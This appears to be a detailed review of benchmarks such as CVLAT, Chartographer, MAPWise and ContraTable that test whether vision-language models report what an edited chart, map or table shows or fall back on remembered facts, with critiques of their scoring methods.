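1. With the edited chart, the model answers Australia 60% of the time and India 31% of the time. The other three options share the remaining 9%, or 3% each. The corrected rates are 0.57 for Australia, the shown value, and 0.28 for India, the remembered value.
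2. With the anonymized chart, it chooses the tallest bar 96% of the time. The other four options average 1%, so this control is 0.95.
3. Without a chart, it answers India 84% of the time, and the other four options average 4%. This control is 0.80.
4. The fidelity score is 0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 0.60, and the alignment score is 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 0.35.
5. The index is (0.60 − 0.35) ÷ (0.60 + 0.35), or about 0.26. The model leans towards the chart.

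Now suppose the model gives the same answers about the edited chart but is worse at reading the anonymized one, scoring 0.60 on that control instead of 0.95. Its fidelity score rises to 0.95 and its index to 0.46. The adjustment makes sense as a way to avoid attributing misreadings to memory, but it means a model can improve its index by reading worse.

### Which models followed the chart

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for all 15 models, with percentages rounded. The two middle columns show answers about the edited charts with real names. The remaining answers about those charts were distractors or Omit.

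| Model | Right on anonymized chart | Right without chart | Gave shown value | Gave real-world value | Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94% | 89% | 91% | 6% | +0.892 (+0.77 to +0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 83% | 79% | 14% | +0.669 (+0.44 to +0.87) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 75% | 81% | 50% | 37% | +0.325 (+0.04 to +0.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 85% | 64% | 31% | +0.310 (+0.05 to +0.56) |
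| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 85% | 49% | 38% | +0.247 (−0.01 to +0.50) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82% | 78% | 56% | 31% | +0.208 (−0.07 to +0.47) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 74% | 46% | 38% | +0.172 (−0.11 to +0.45) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 75% | 49% | 43% | +0.120 (−0.15 to +0.39) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 63% | 33% | 47% | +0.048 (−0.27 to +0.36) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 33% | 54% | −0.106 (−0.37 to +0.15) |
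| Grok-4.3 | 34% | 64% | 17% | 60% | −0.293 (−0.48 to −0.10) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 77% | 25% | 55% | −0.339 (−0.52 to −0.15) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60% | 63% | 28% | 54% | −0.358 (−0.61 to −0.10) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 63% | 38% | 51% | −0.496 (−0.72 to −0.25) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36% | 58% | 17% | 58% | −0.594 (−0.78 to −0.37) |

Lee and colleagues call the nine models with a positive index visualization-oriented and the six with a negative index factual knowledge-oriented. But for six of the 15, the interval includes zero, so it is unclear which way they lean. GPT-5.5 is one of these six, though its interval only just includes zero. Of the other nine models, four clearly favour the chart and five clearly favour memory. The intervals are wide because there are only 48 questions. Asking each question 120 times gives a precise result for that question but little evidence of how a model would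 do on others.

The most encouraging result came from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which recalled 89% of the facts without a chart but gave the real-world value only 6% of the time when a chart contradicted it. Evidently, a model can recall most of the facts and still follow a chart that contradicts them.

Grok-4.20, whose score hardly changed between VLAT and reVLAT, has the lowest index. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the fall in score and the index is only about −0.1. Randomized charts are still useful for measuring how well a model reads, but the size of the fall does not reliably predict what the model will do when a chart contradicts a fact it learned in training.

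#### People on the same questions

Lee and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to 30 people in the United States, without telling them that the data were false. On average, they chose the shown value 61% of the time and the real-world value 13% of the time. All 30 had a positive index, which averaged +0.64 and ranged from +0.12 to +0.94. After correction for guessing, their average score was 53.71%, close to the 51.91% of the original VLAT participants, so the false data don't seem to have made the charts much harder.

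The index for people isn't directly comparable with the models' because people never saw the anonymized charts or answered the questions without charts. Without those answers, we don't know how many of the facts they knew. A person who doesn't know which of two countries has the larger economy has no memory to override and will follow the chart by default. The raw percentages are a safer comparison. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the shown value more often than people did, and gave the real-world value about as often or less often. The other 13 models gave the real-world value at least twice as often as people did.

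### Problems with the index

Scores are least reliable for models that did badly on a control, because dividing by a small number can produce a very large one. If the corrected rate is 0.10 on the edited chart and 0.05 on the anonymized chart, the fidelity score is 2, although the model has hardly shown that it can read either chart. With a control rate of exactly zero, the same 0.10 would give a score of 100,000. The published averages are all below 1.5, so either no question produced that combination or the calculation handled such questions differently.

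The two Grok models show the effect. On the edited charts, both gave the shown value 17% of the time, and they gave the real-world value 58% and 60% of the time. Despite these similar results, their indexes are −0.594 and −0.293. Grok-4.3 has a fidelity score of 1.070, which taken literally means it followed the charts slightly better when they contradicted its memory than when it had nothing to remember. Both models seldom gave the shown value, so the negative sign is believable for both, but the difference between their indexes probably isn't.

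Averaging over questions can also make the measures disagree. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher alignment score (0.671) than fidelity score (0.552), which suggests that it favours memory, but its index is positive. The index gives each question equal weight, while a few very large ratios can raise an average score. An index near zero is also hard to interpret, because a model could get one by following the chart on half the questions and its memory on the other half, or by choosing distractors so often that both corrected rates are zero. Lee and colleagues advise reading the index together with the share of answers that match neither source.

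A simpler measure is the difference between how often a model was right on the anonymized charts and how often it gave the shown value with the real names restored. If the anonymized charts are a fair test of reading, this is roughly how often memory overrode a chart the model could read. By this measure, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 3 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 12 and GPT-5.5 lost 26. Llama 4 Maverick lost the most, 39 points, although its index is only −0.106.

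Grok-4.20 lost just 18 points because it could read so few of the charts. It gave the real-world value in 58% of its answers but was right on only 36% of the anonymized charts. Memory override can't account for more than 36 of those 58 points, and 18 is more likely. In most of the remaining cases, it presumably couldn't read the chart and answered from memory, which counts as misreading. Grok-4.20 is therefore a poor example of memory overruling a chart, even though it has the most negative index. Qwen3-VL-32B is a much better example because it read 73% of the anonymized charts correctly but gave the shown value only 38% of the time.

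#### The three sizes of Qwen3-VL

The 8B, 32B and 235B versions of Qwen3-VL (the numbers are billions of parameters) all scored about 63% without the charts. Yet the smallest has an index of +0.048, while the larger two have indexes of −0.496 and −0.358. Lee and colleagues infer that the three versions have the same facts available but differ in how strongly they rely on those facts over a chart.

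But the 32B model gave the value shown on the chart more often than the 8B model did (38% against 33%). The 8B model's index is higher largely because it was much worse at reading the anonymized charts (46% against 73%). The 32B model would therefore have been the better choice for someone who only wants the value on the chart, despite its lower index. Lee and colleagues also ran the two smaller models in compressed 4-bit versions on their own machines and the largest through an online service, which may have affected the results. The other families don't show a consistent effect of size either.

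#### Reasoning at its lowest setting

Many current models can reason before they answer. Lee and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and otherwise set it as low as possible, to make the results easier to reproduce. It was off for the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and both Grok models. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had the best result, was one of the few models that could still do some reasoning, at a "low" setting. Its lead is so large that reasoning may not explain it, but the comparison is uneven.

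Testing models with little or no reasoning may matter a good deal for GPT-5.5. It scored 66% on reVLAT, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 91% on new charts made by Seto and colleagues. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the charts differed and the second test had no Omit option. Both Grok models also improved greatly on VLAT and reVLAT when a prompt asked them to explain their steps. CVLAT's main results describe models that answer almost at once, whereas people who use them for real work will often have reasoning switched on.

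#### Are anonymized charts a fair test of reading?

The fidelity score depends on the assumption that an anonymized chart is exactly as hard to read as the same chart with real names. The anonymized chart may well be easier, because short labels take up less space and "Country B" in a question is easy to match with "Country B" on an axis. If so, some of the errors on the named charts are ordinary misreadings that the score wrongly counts as effects of memory. Neutral labels could also make a chart harder to read, since "Country 3" and "Country 8" are easier to confuse than Brazil and Japan. Invented names of normal length, such as those of fictional countries, would be closer to the real ones.

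There is also no run that uses neutral names and omits the chart. Hong and colleagues included one, and it showed that GPT-4 could pick the right education level more than half the time without seeing any data. Changing the order of the options stops a model from gaining by always choosing the first one, but the model can still gain by preferring a particular kind of answer. Hong and colleagues also point out that labels can be more or less anonymous. "Company 3" still reveals that the chart is about companies.

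In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) applied the same logic to UML class diagrams, which show the parts of a program as boxes and the relationships between them as arrows. An arrow from Dog to Animal, for instance, can mean that Dog inherits the properties of Animal. The researchers reversed the arrows to contradict what the names suggest, and made a neutral version with only the initials, D and A. They also kept a version with real names and the expected arrow, which has no equivalent in CVLAT and helps show whether a model has trouble with the named diagrams even when nothing conflicts.

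Reversing the arrow cut the average accuracy of eight open models by 33 percentage points. Drawing the diagrams up to twice as large didn't remove the effect, so low resolution is unlikely to be the main cause. The loss was about 50 points for inheritance, where names like Dog and Animal make the expected direction obvious, but only 8 for dependency, where one part uses another. Some of that difference arises because the models already scored poorly on dependency with the expected arrow.

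On diagrams with only two boxes, GPT-5.4 did no worse when the arrow was reversed (90.73% before and 91.10% after), while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 97.95% to 87.95%. When Cheng and colleagues used three boxes and reversed all the relations, GPT-5.4 scored 86.05% and GPT-5.4 Mini 65.41%. No CVLAT results seem to be available yet for models newer than the 15 that Lee and colleagues tested.

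## Answers that stay the same when a chart's data change

CVLAT only works with facts that a model probably knows, but most charts people ask about contain figures that no model has learned. Chartographer, which Jiang and colleagues released in May 2026, takes charts of this kind from published tests and changes their data.

One of their charts has a line for metal prices that peaks in May 2024. They changed the data to move the peak to December 2024 and asked again when it was. GPT-5.4 answered December, which is a *correct update*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November, which is a *noisy update*, a wrong answer that differs from the one the model gave for the original chart. Answering May again would have been a *stale answer*, a wrong answer that repeats the earlier one. These terms apply only when the model answered the original chart correctly.

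A stale answer does not necessarily mean that the model's memory overrode the chart. "Jupiter" on the planet chart is a fact about the world, but few people know when metal prices peaked, so new price data need not contradict anything well known. If memory is involved, the model may remember the chart itself, because it could have seen a public test chart in training along with its question and answer. The model may also have failed to notice what changed.

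### How Chartographer changes a chart

The charts come from three collections. The oldest, *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022), has 9,600 questions written by people and 23,100 generated from chart summaries. *CharXiv* supplies the scientific charts. *ChartMuseum* (2025) has a wide range of real charts, and many of its questions depend on comparing shapes, colours or lines.

Jiang and colleagues process each chart in five steps:

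1. GPT-5.2 writes out the chart's data, and a plotting program that draws the chart from them.
2. It compares the redrawn chart with the original, diagnoses the differences and revises the data or the program, up to five times.
3. Human reviewers, all of them members of the research team, inspect the difficult cases and reject charts that they can't reproduce faithfully.
4. GPT-5.2 writes a second program that generates new data in the same format. Ten runs of this program give ten variants of the chart. The new data have to change values, rankings or trends substantially, not just add a little noise.
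5. A third program calculates the correct answer from each variant's data. The question normally stays the same, word for word.

This produces thousands of questions without anyone labeling the new charts by hand. However, the program gets the answer from the data rather than the picture, so it can't check whether the answer is easy to see.

Jiang and colleagues began with 462 questions and kept 440: 150 from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv and 142 from ChartMuseum. Most of the charts they dropped were extremely dense or had unusual designs, such as flow diagrams with many crossing paths.

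### Why the unaltered chart has to be redrawn

Every variant has new data and was redrawn by a program, so Jiang and colleagues also test each model on a redrawn chart that keeps the original data.

GPT-4.1 mini's results on CharXiv show why this control is needed. The model scored 41.2% on the original charts, 62.2% on the charts redrawn with the old data, and 47.6% on the variants with new data. Changing the data lowered its score by about 15 percentage points, but a comparison of only the originals and the variants would show a gain, because the cleaner drawing raised the score by more than the new data lowered it.

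Some of the originals are blurry because the collections' creators copied them from web pages and papers. When Jiang and colleagues shrank the redrawn ChartMuseum charts to half their width and height, the average score of five GPT models fell from 53.5% to 51.1%, close to their 51.4% on the originals. The team also judged 138 of the 142 redrawn ChartMuseum questions to be about as hard as before, two easier and two harder.

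The table gives average accuracy for nine proprietary models and six small open ones.

| | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| ChartQA, open | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| CharXiv, open | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% |

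The clearest case is ChartMuseum, where redrawing the charts barely changed the proprietary models' scores, but changing the data lowered them by about 12 points. Scores on the variants with changed data were statistically significantly lower than on the original charts for seven of the nine models. On CharXiv, no model's score differed significantly between the originals and the variants, though comparing the variants with the redrawn charts suggests a small loss.

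### Gains that hide losses

A model's average accuracy can stay the same even if it fails on variants of many charts it had answered correctly. In this invented example, a model answers one question about each of 100 charts, then the same question about one variant of each chart.

| | Original solved | Original missed | All charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of charts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right on the original | 60 | 0 | 60 |
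| Right on the variant | 42 | 20 | 62 |

Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, although the model fails on the variants of 18 of the 60 charts it had solved. *Conditional variant accuracy* is accuracy on the variants of charts whose originals the model solved, which here is 42 out of 60, or 70%. It is usually higher than overall accuracy because the charts a model has solved tend to be easier.

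In the real results, conditional variant accuracy is the share of correct updates:

| | Correct update | Noisy update | Stale answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

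When these models fail on a changed chart, they give a new wrong answer (a noisy update) far more often than they repeat their old answer (a stale answer). This is true in every row.

New data don't always change a chart's correct answer, which can skew the shares. If three of a chart's ten variants kept the old answer, a model that ignored the data would be scored as updating correctly 30% of the time. It could never give a stale answer on those three variants, so the stale shares in the table understate how often models repeat an old answer when the correct one changes. Noisy updates can also include cases where the answer should have stayed the same. On one CharXiv variant, the correct answer was the same line as before, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all switched to a different line.

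#### Text questions and visual questions

ChartMuseum labels its questions by the kind of reasoning they need. The proprietary models' conditional accuracy was 78.7% on text questions, whose answers depend on words or numbers printed on the chart, and 46.0% on visual questions, whose answers depend on the drawn shapes. The open models scored 48.2% on text questions and 33.1% on visual ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the widest gaps, with 95.2% on text questions and 46.8% on visual ones.

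This suggests that the models mostly have trouble reading the changed charts. A model that had memorized ChartMuseum's answers would have them for both text and visual questions, so memory alone wouldn't explain the gap between them. Memory could still contribute if models give a remembered answer when they can't make out the shapes, which counts as misreading.

### Do stale answers come from memorized charts?

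Jiang and colleagues think memorization may explain some of the unchanged answers, and they looked for signs of it in the models' explanations. One chart shows the ages at which people take part in various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. After the data changed, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all repeated the old answer, watching TV. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same explanation before and after the change.

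Jiang and colleagues then compared all the stale answers that these three models gave on ChartMuseum with an equal number of noisy updates. Another model scored each explanation from 0 to 100 on how much it reused claims from the explanation of the original chart. Average scores were 86 to 89 for stale answers and 58 to 66 for noisy updates. This is weak evidence of memory, because an explanation that ends in the same answer will naturally make many of the same claims. A fairer comparison would use variants where the model gave the old answer and it was still correct. Jiang and colleagues accept that their comparison can't distinguish memorization from the other possible causes.

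The models' release dates are evidence against memorized test answers as a general explanation. GPT-4o, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 came out before ChartMuseum, so they are unlikely to have trained on its questions. Yet 13% to 18% of their answers on its variants were stale, compared with 7% to 12% for six models released well after it, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older models may have seen some of the charts elsewhere on the web, but not the new questions and answers.

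ChartQA has been public the longest and had the fewest stale answers. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, found signs of leaked test data mainly in proprietary models and older tests. In Chartographer, by contrast, stale answers are most common in open models and on the newer tests. Proprietary models may have memorized much of ChartQA, but if so, they evidently read its charts well enough that memorization makes little difference.

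#### Charts that look alike

A model may repeat an answer because it does not detect the difference between the two charts. In the activities chart, the answer depends on the lengths of irregular bands with no marked endpoints, and the variant has a similar overall shape. The image encoder may lose such details before the language model can use them, a weakness that *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) identifies. Bansal, Soselia and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAB*, changed one to three values in a chart and asked models to find the differences. GPT-4o and several open models did much worse on complex designs, such as radar charts, than on ordinary bars and lines.

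*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models repeat answers about pictures they can't have memorized. It uses 687 pairs of images, about three quarters of them generated from scratch, in which a small edit changes the answer to a visual puzzle. Among pairs where a model got at least one image right, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the same answer to both images 48% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 13% and GPT-5.5 6%. In a further test with some of the generated puzzles, models repeated answers less often as the edits became larger. So weaker models often repeat answers even without any memory of the test, and how often models do this depends on how visible the change is.

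Zhu and colleagues also edited parts of the images that were irrelevant to the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 2% of these edits and GPT-5-mini after 40%. Some of the noisy updates in Chartographer could likewise be instability rather than responses to the new data.

A model can also give a stale answer by chance. The activities chart has only three time wasters, so a random wrong guess will match the old answer half the time. Across ChartMuseum, about 22% of the proprietary models' errors on variants of charts they had solved were stale answers. Random wrong guesses would produce about the same share if a typical question had five or six plausible answers.

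Jiang and colleagues show each chart in a separate request. In ordinary use, the earlier answer may still be in the conversation, such as when an agent rechecks a dashboard after it refreshes. When Zhu and colleagues showed both images of a pair in one conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39% of the eligible pairs, compared with 7% when it saw them separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o repeated itself much less. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover slightly different sets of pairs.

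#### Harder variants

New data can make a question harder even when its wording stays the same. In the metals chart, the original peak fell on a month printed on the axis. The new peak fell in December, which had no label, so the models had to work out the month from its neighbours, and two of them chose the nearest label, "Nov". A model could make that error without remembering the original chart. People who write questions for a real chart probably choose comparisons that are reasonably clear, whereas a program that generates data may leave two bars almost equal. The team checked the difficulty of the redrawn charts but not of the variants.

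A similar problem affected GSM-Symbolic, a text-only test that changes the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems. Its creators took lower scores on the changed problems as a sign that models don't really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in score for only eight. The changed problems also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight.

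One remedy is to sort the variants by whether the original method of solution still works, as *MATH-Perturb* (2025) does. On the metals chart, the original method would still work if the peak moved to another labelled month, but it would fail if the peak moved to December. If models failed only on variants where the original method no longer works, memorized answers would be a poor explanation.

#### Lucky answers to the original

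Conditional variant accuracy is also biased downward. It counts only the originals that a model solved, so the model starts at 100% and its score can only stay there or fall. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, or will have come from charts that the model reads correctly only part of the time. Because of *regression to the mean*, the model would miss some of them on a second attempt even if nothing had changed.

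The redrawn charts show how large the effect could be. The table gives the share of charts that the models solved in their original form but missed once redrawn. It pools all 15 models' answers, using Jiang and colleagues' published counts and scores.

| | Missed when only redrawn | Missed with changed data |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 5% | 10% |
| CharXiv | 17% | 33% |
| ChartMuseum | 22% | 45% |

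In each collection, redrawing a solved chart with the same data produced about half as many failures as changing the data. Memorized answers can't account for the failures on redrawn charts, because the old answer was still correct. That leaves about half of the apparent loss to be explained by memory, harder variants and unnoticed changes together.

Jiang and colleagues also selected charts by success on the redrawn version instead of the original, and the results barely changed. This selection is still biased because it relies on a single success. Their repeated runs are more helpful. On ChartMuseum, five GPT models produced 321 cases in which a model solved the original chart but missed at least one of its ten variants. In 216 of these, the model solved the original in all three runs and missed at least one variant in every run. Luck is unlikely to explain so many cases, but even a model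 that reads 90% of variants correctly would miss at least one of ten about 65% of the time.

An older method compares a model's accuracy over many attempts at the original and modified versions of a problem, rather than relying on one answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used it on 20 maths problems that Minerva had solved. The model's accuracy was not clearly higher with the original wording, which suggested little memorization.

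#### Tests that would separate the explanations

Asking each question without its chart would be an easy first step, but a model that still answered "watching TV" might only be guessing a typical answer. In *DynaMath* (2024), a test of visual maths, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly gave the period of a wave as 2π whatever the graph showed, probably because 2π is the usual answer in textbooks. Removing the chart would also miss any answer that a model remembers only when it sees the chart.

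Another approach is to check whether the model can reconstruct the test question from memory. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that 12 language models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on medical multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. If answers that stayed the same after the data changed were more common on chart questions a model could reconstruct, memorization would be a more likely explanation, although well-known questions may also differ in difficulty.

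Deliberately training a model on the test gives firmer evidence about what memorization does. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* with photographs and other images, which they edited to change the answers without making the questions harder. An ordinary copy of LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.8% on the original images and 69.3% on the edited ones. A copy that had trained on the test three times scored 54.3% on the originals and 38.2% on the edited images. Repeating the experiment with ChartMuseum would show how many stale answers memorization can add, but not how many it did add in a commercial model.

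Jiang and colleagues could also run a more direct test on the answers they have already collected. They could treat one of the ten variants as the original, take the models that solved it, and count how often those models repeat its answer on other variants where it is wrong. The models can't have memorized a newly generated chart, so any repeats would have other causes, such as lucky answers, similar-looking charts or small sets of options. If models repeat the published chart's answer no more often than they repeat the variant's, memory of the published chart isn't needed to explain their stale answers.

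## Edited maps and tables, and questions that combine several facts

A model can answer most of the questions described so far by reading one or two values. Questions about maps and tables are often longer, and the page may not show every fact they need. In *MAPWise* (2024), Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues ask about a map that colours each US state by its value: "How many states bordering Canada have a value lower than New Mexico?" The map shows the values but covers only the United States, so the model has to know which states border Canada.

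Answering takes about four steps:

1. List the states that border Canada, from knowledge.
2. Find those states and New Mexico on the map, by label or by outline.
3. Match their colours to the legend.
4. Count the states with a lower value than New Mexico.

A model that used only the map would fail at the first step, and one that relied on memory at the third step would be wrong whenever the map showed unfamiliar data. A wrong count doesn't show which step failed. HallusionBench's map with Delaware and Arizona swapped is simpler in this respect, because everything needed for the answer is on the map.

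### Overriding one fact and keeping the rest

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this mixture of sources using only text. One of their examples is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

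GPT-4o and GPT-5 read a premise about cause and effect and then answered a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be right half the time. When the premise agreed with what the models knew, they were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as a claim that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%.

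Some of those errors may be reasonable answers to odd questions. One example pairs the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand with the question of whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Many people would say no, because too much water kills a cactus. A map question is less ambiguous, because New Mexico's colour matches one part of the legend whatever the reader believes about the state.

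Yamin and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then trained them further on questions with false premises. In a third of these questions the premise was irrelevant, as in asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. The models soon learned to repeat the place named in the premise, which is right for the Paris question but wrong for the New York one, and they never did well on irrelevant premises. When training included false premises from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst type of question. Small models can evidently learn to combine the two sources, but they are hard to teach afterwards when a new fact matters.

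### MAPWise's edited maps

MAPWise contains 3,000 questions about maps of the United States, India and China. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues edited the maps for 240 of the US questions in three ways.

| Edit | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary names | Every state gets an invented name, so Alabama becomes Aquilis | Outlines, positions, colours |
| Shuffled names | The states exchange names, so Alabama becomes Montana | Outlines, positions, colours |
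| Jumbled values | The states exchange values, and therefore colours | Outlines, positions, names, legend |

Each edit affects the Canada question differently. With jumbled values, the remembered list of border states is still correct and only the colours are new. With imaginary names, the model can no longer look for "Montana" on the map, but it can recognise the states' outlines or use the prompt's list of real and invented names. Shuffled names are the most awkward, because the knowledge that the original question required now leads to errors. The state on the Gulf coast is now labelled Montana, so if the map is treated as correct, Montana does not border Canada. A model that recalls the border states by name would count it anyway.

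The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and the average for four small open models (Idefics 2, InternLM-XComposer2, CogAgent and Qwen-VL). All five models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. For single answers and lists, the percentage is the share of correct items that the model named.

| Type of answer | Model | Original | Imaginary names | Shuffled names | Jumbled values |
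|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Gemini | 59% | 53% | 63% | 53% |
| | Open models | 47% | 51% | 54% | 37% |
| Single word, often a state | Gemini | 35% | 24% | 25% | 30% |
| | Open models | 18% | 1% | 12% | 14% |
| Count | Gemini | 20% | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| | Open models | 16% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Range in the legend | Gemini | 35% | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| | Open models | 15% | 11% | 14% | 12% |
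| List of states | Gemini | 60% | 38% | 26% | 45% |
| | Open models | 40% | 6% | 13% | 39% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report results for GPT-4o, but 23 of its 24 scores under this prompt are between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points above Gemini's. Two separate models would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the GPT-4o figures are best ignored.

Changing the names lowered scores most on questions whose answer is a name. With shuffled names, Gemini's score on questions answered with a list fell from 60% to 26%, while its scores on counts and ranges rose slightly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models can usually follow the instructions but make mistakes when producing the new names, because they rely on internal knowledge or make something up.

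This is plausible for lists, but the steady scores on counts and ranges are weak evidence that the models did not rely on prior knowledge. The answer to a question about the lowest range on the west coast, for example, doesn't depend on what the states are called. A model can ignore the new labels, recognise California by its outline and still answer correctly.

The near-zero scores with imaginary names seem to reflect trouble with an unusual instruction, and probably have little to do with models recalling facts rather than reading the map. A model had to find the right state and then give its invented name from a long list, but the open models mostly made up names instead.

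Of the three edits, jumbling the values is the most similar to swapping the planets, but the jumbled values often don't contradict anything a model is likely to know. One of the US subjects, for example, is weekly allocations of COVID-19 vaccine. The edit may also make a map harder to read, because neighbouring states often have similar values and a random shuffle breaks up those blocks of colour. After this edit, Gemini did worse on lists but better on counts, where its right answers rose from 9 to 14 out of about 45. With so few questions of each type, differences of this size could easily be chance.

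The models also read the original maps poorly, so many of their errors on the edited ones are presumably ordinary misreadings. People scored between 89% and 100% on questions about the unedited US maps, depending on the type of question.

MAPWise's maps with shuffled state names could have given much better evidence about memory if the scoring had separated wrong answers by type instead of counting them all the same. Suppose the correct answer is "Montana", the label now on Alabama's outline. A model that answers "Alabama" has probably found the right place and named it from memory, whereas one that answers "Ohio" has more likely misread the map.

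Gemini's results also depended on the prompt. A second prompt listed fixed steps to follow: identify the region, name the relevant places, read their values and then reason. With this prompt, Gemini's score on lists fell from 63% on the original maps to 10% on maps with shuffled names. Naming the places before reading their values may have encouraged it to list the real states, though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not test that explanation.

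### Newer map tests

More recent map tests mostly change something other than the facts. A test by Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, is the most useful for interpreting MAPWise because it causes large drops in accuracy without contradicting anything a model could remember.

One test uses contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value. Each plot has a marked point and only two printed values, one on the innermost ring around the point and one on the next ring out. Each value is always printed on its own ring, but the inner ring's value is nearer to the point in half of the plots and the outer ring's value is nearer in the rest. The model has to classify the marked point as higher or lower than its surroundings.

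GPT-6.1 Sol answered 138 of 140 questions correctly when the inner ring's value was nearer, but only 82 of 140 when the outer ring's value was nearer. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 96% to 48%. Two of the researchers, who had not seen the solutions, answered 107 of 108 such questions correctly.

Most of the models tested could copy the printed numbers correctly but attached them to the wrong line. This is a misreading, just like matching a planet's name to the wrong bubble. The crowded labels of the small north-eastern states could cause the same error on a map of the United States. On an unedited map, a model that confuses two labels may still answer correctly because it knows the states' outlines. Once the names are shuffled, that knowledge no longer helps, and the score falls even if memory never overrides a label that the model has matched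 correctly.

*MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested maps that contradict a convention instead of a fact. Some of its maps reverse the usual rule that darker shades mean higher values. Of 15 design changes, including rotating the map and removing the legend, reversing the colours caused the largest drop in performance for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL. So models may also rely on learned map conventions, which could cause errors even when the subject of the map is unfamiliar. The study did not test maps with misleading content.

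Two other papers test whether models need the map to answer. *MapVerse* (2026) compares answers with and without the map to detect "muscle memory" of public maps. *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026), a study of map colours, ran InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B without its maps. The models averaged 27.95%, while guessing would give about 27.8%. Its questions therefore seem to test only reading, so they can't show what happens when a map contradicts a remembered value.

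### ContraTable's football database

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested longer questions on tables whose facts had changed. Their test, ContraTable, uses data from Transfermarkt, a website about football players and transfers. It supplies the tables as comma-separated text, so the models do not have to read an image.

Wang and Liu made an altered copy of the database in which countries have different capitals and continents, clubs belong to different countries and play in different stadiums, and players have different citizenships and dates of birth. They swapped names and categories one for one within each column, so every new value is a real one. If a country's name changed, its code changed too. They shifted heights and dates by small amounts and left the records of transfers and matches unchanged. The changes have to be consistent because a question may link several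 tables. If an altered club kept its old country code in one of them, a question about its country would have two defensible answers.

The test has 214 questions, each asked once about the original database and once about the altered one. They fall into three levels:

- Look-up (61 questions) needs one row of one table, such as a player's height.
- Joins (79 questions) link rows in different tables, such as a club's row and the row for its country.
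- Temporal reasoning (74 questions) requires the model to work out which rows matter first, for example by finding a player's last transfer before a given date.

The models were told to use only the tables and to give a short answer with a brief explanation. GPT-4o graded the whole response, so a correct answer could fail if its explanation contradicted the table.

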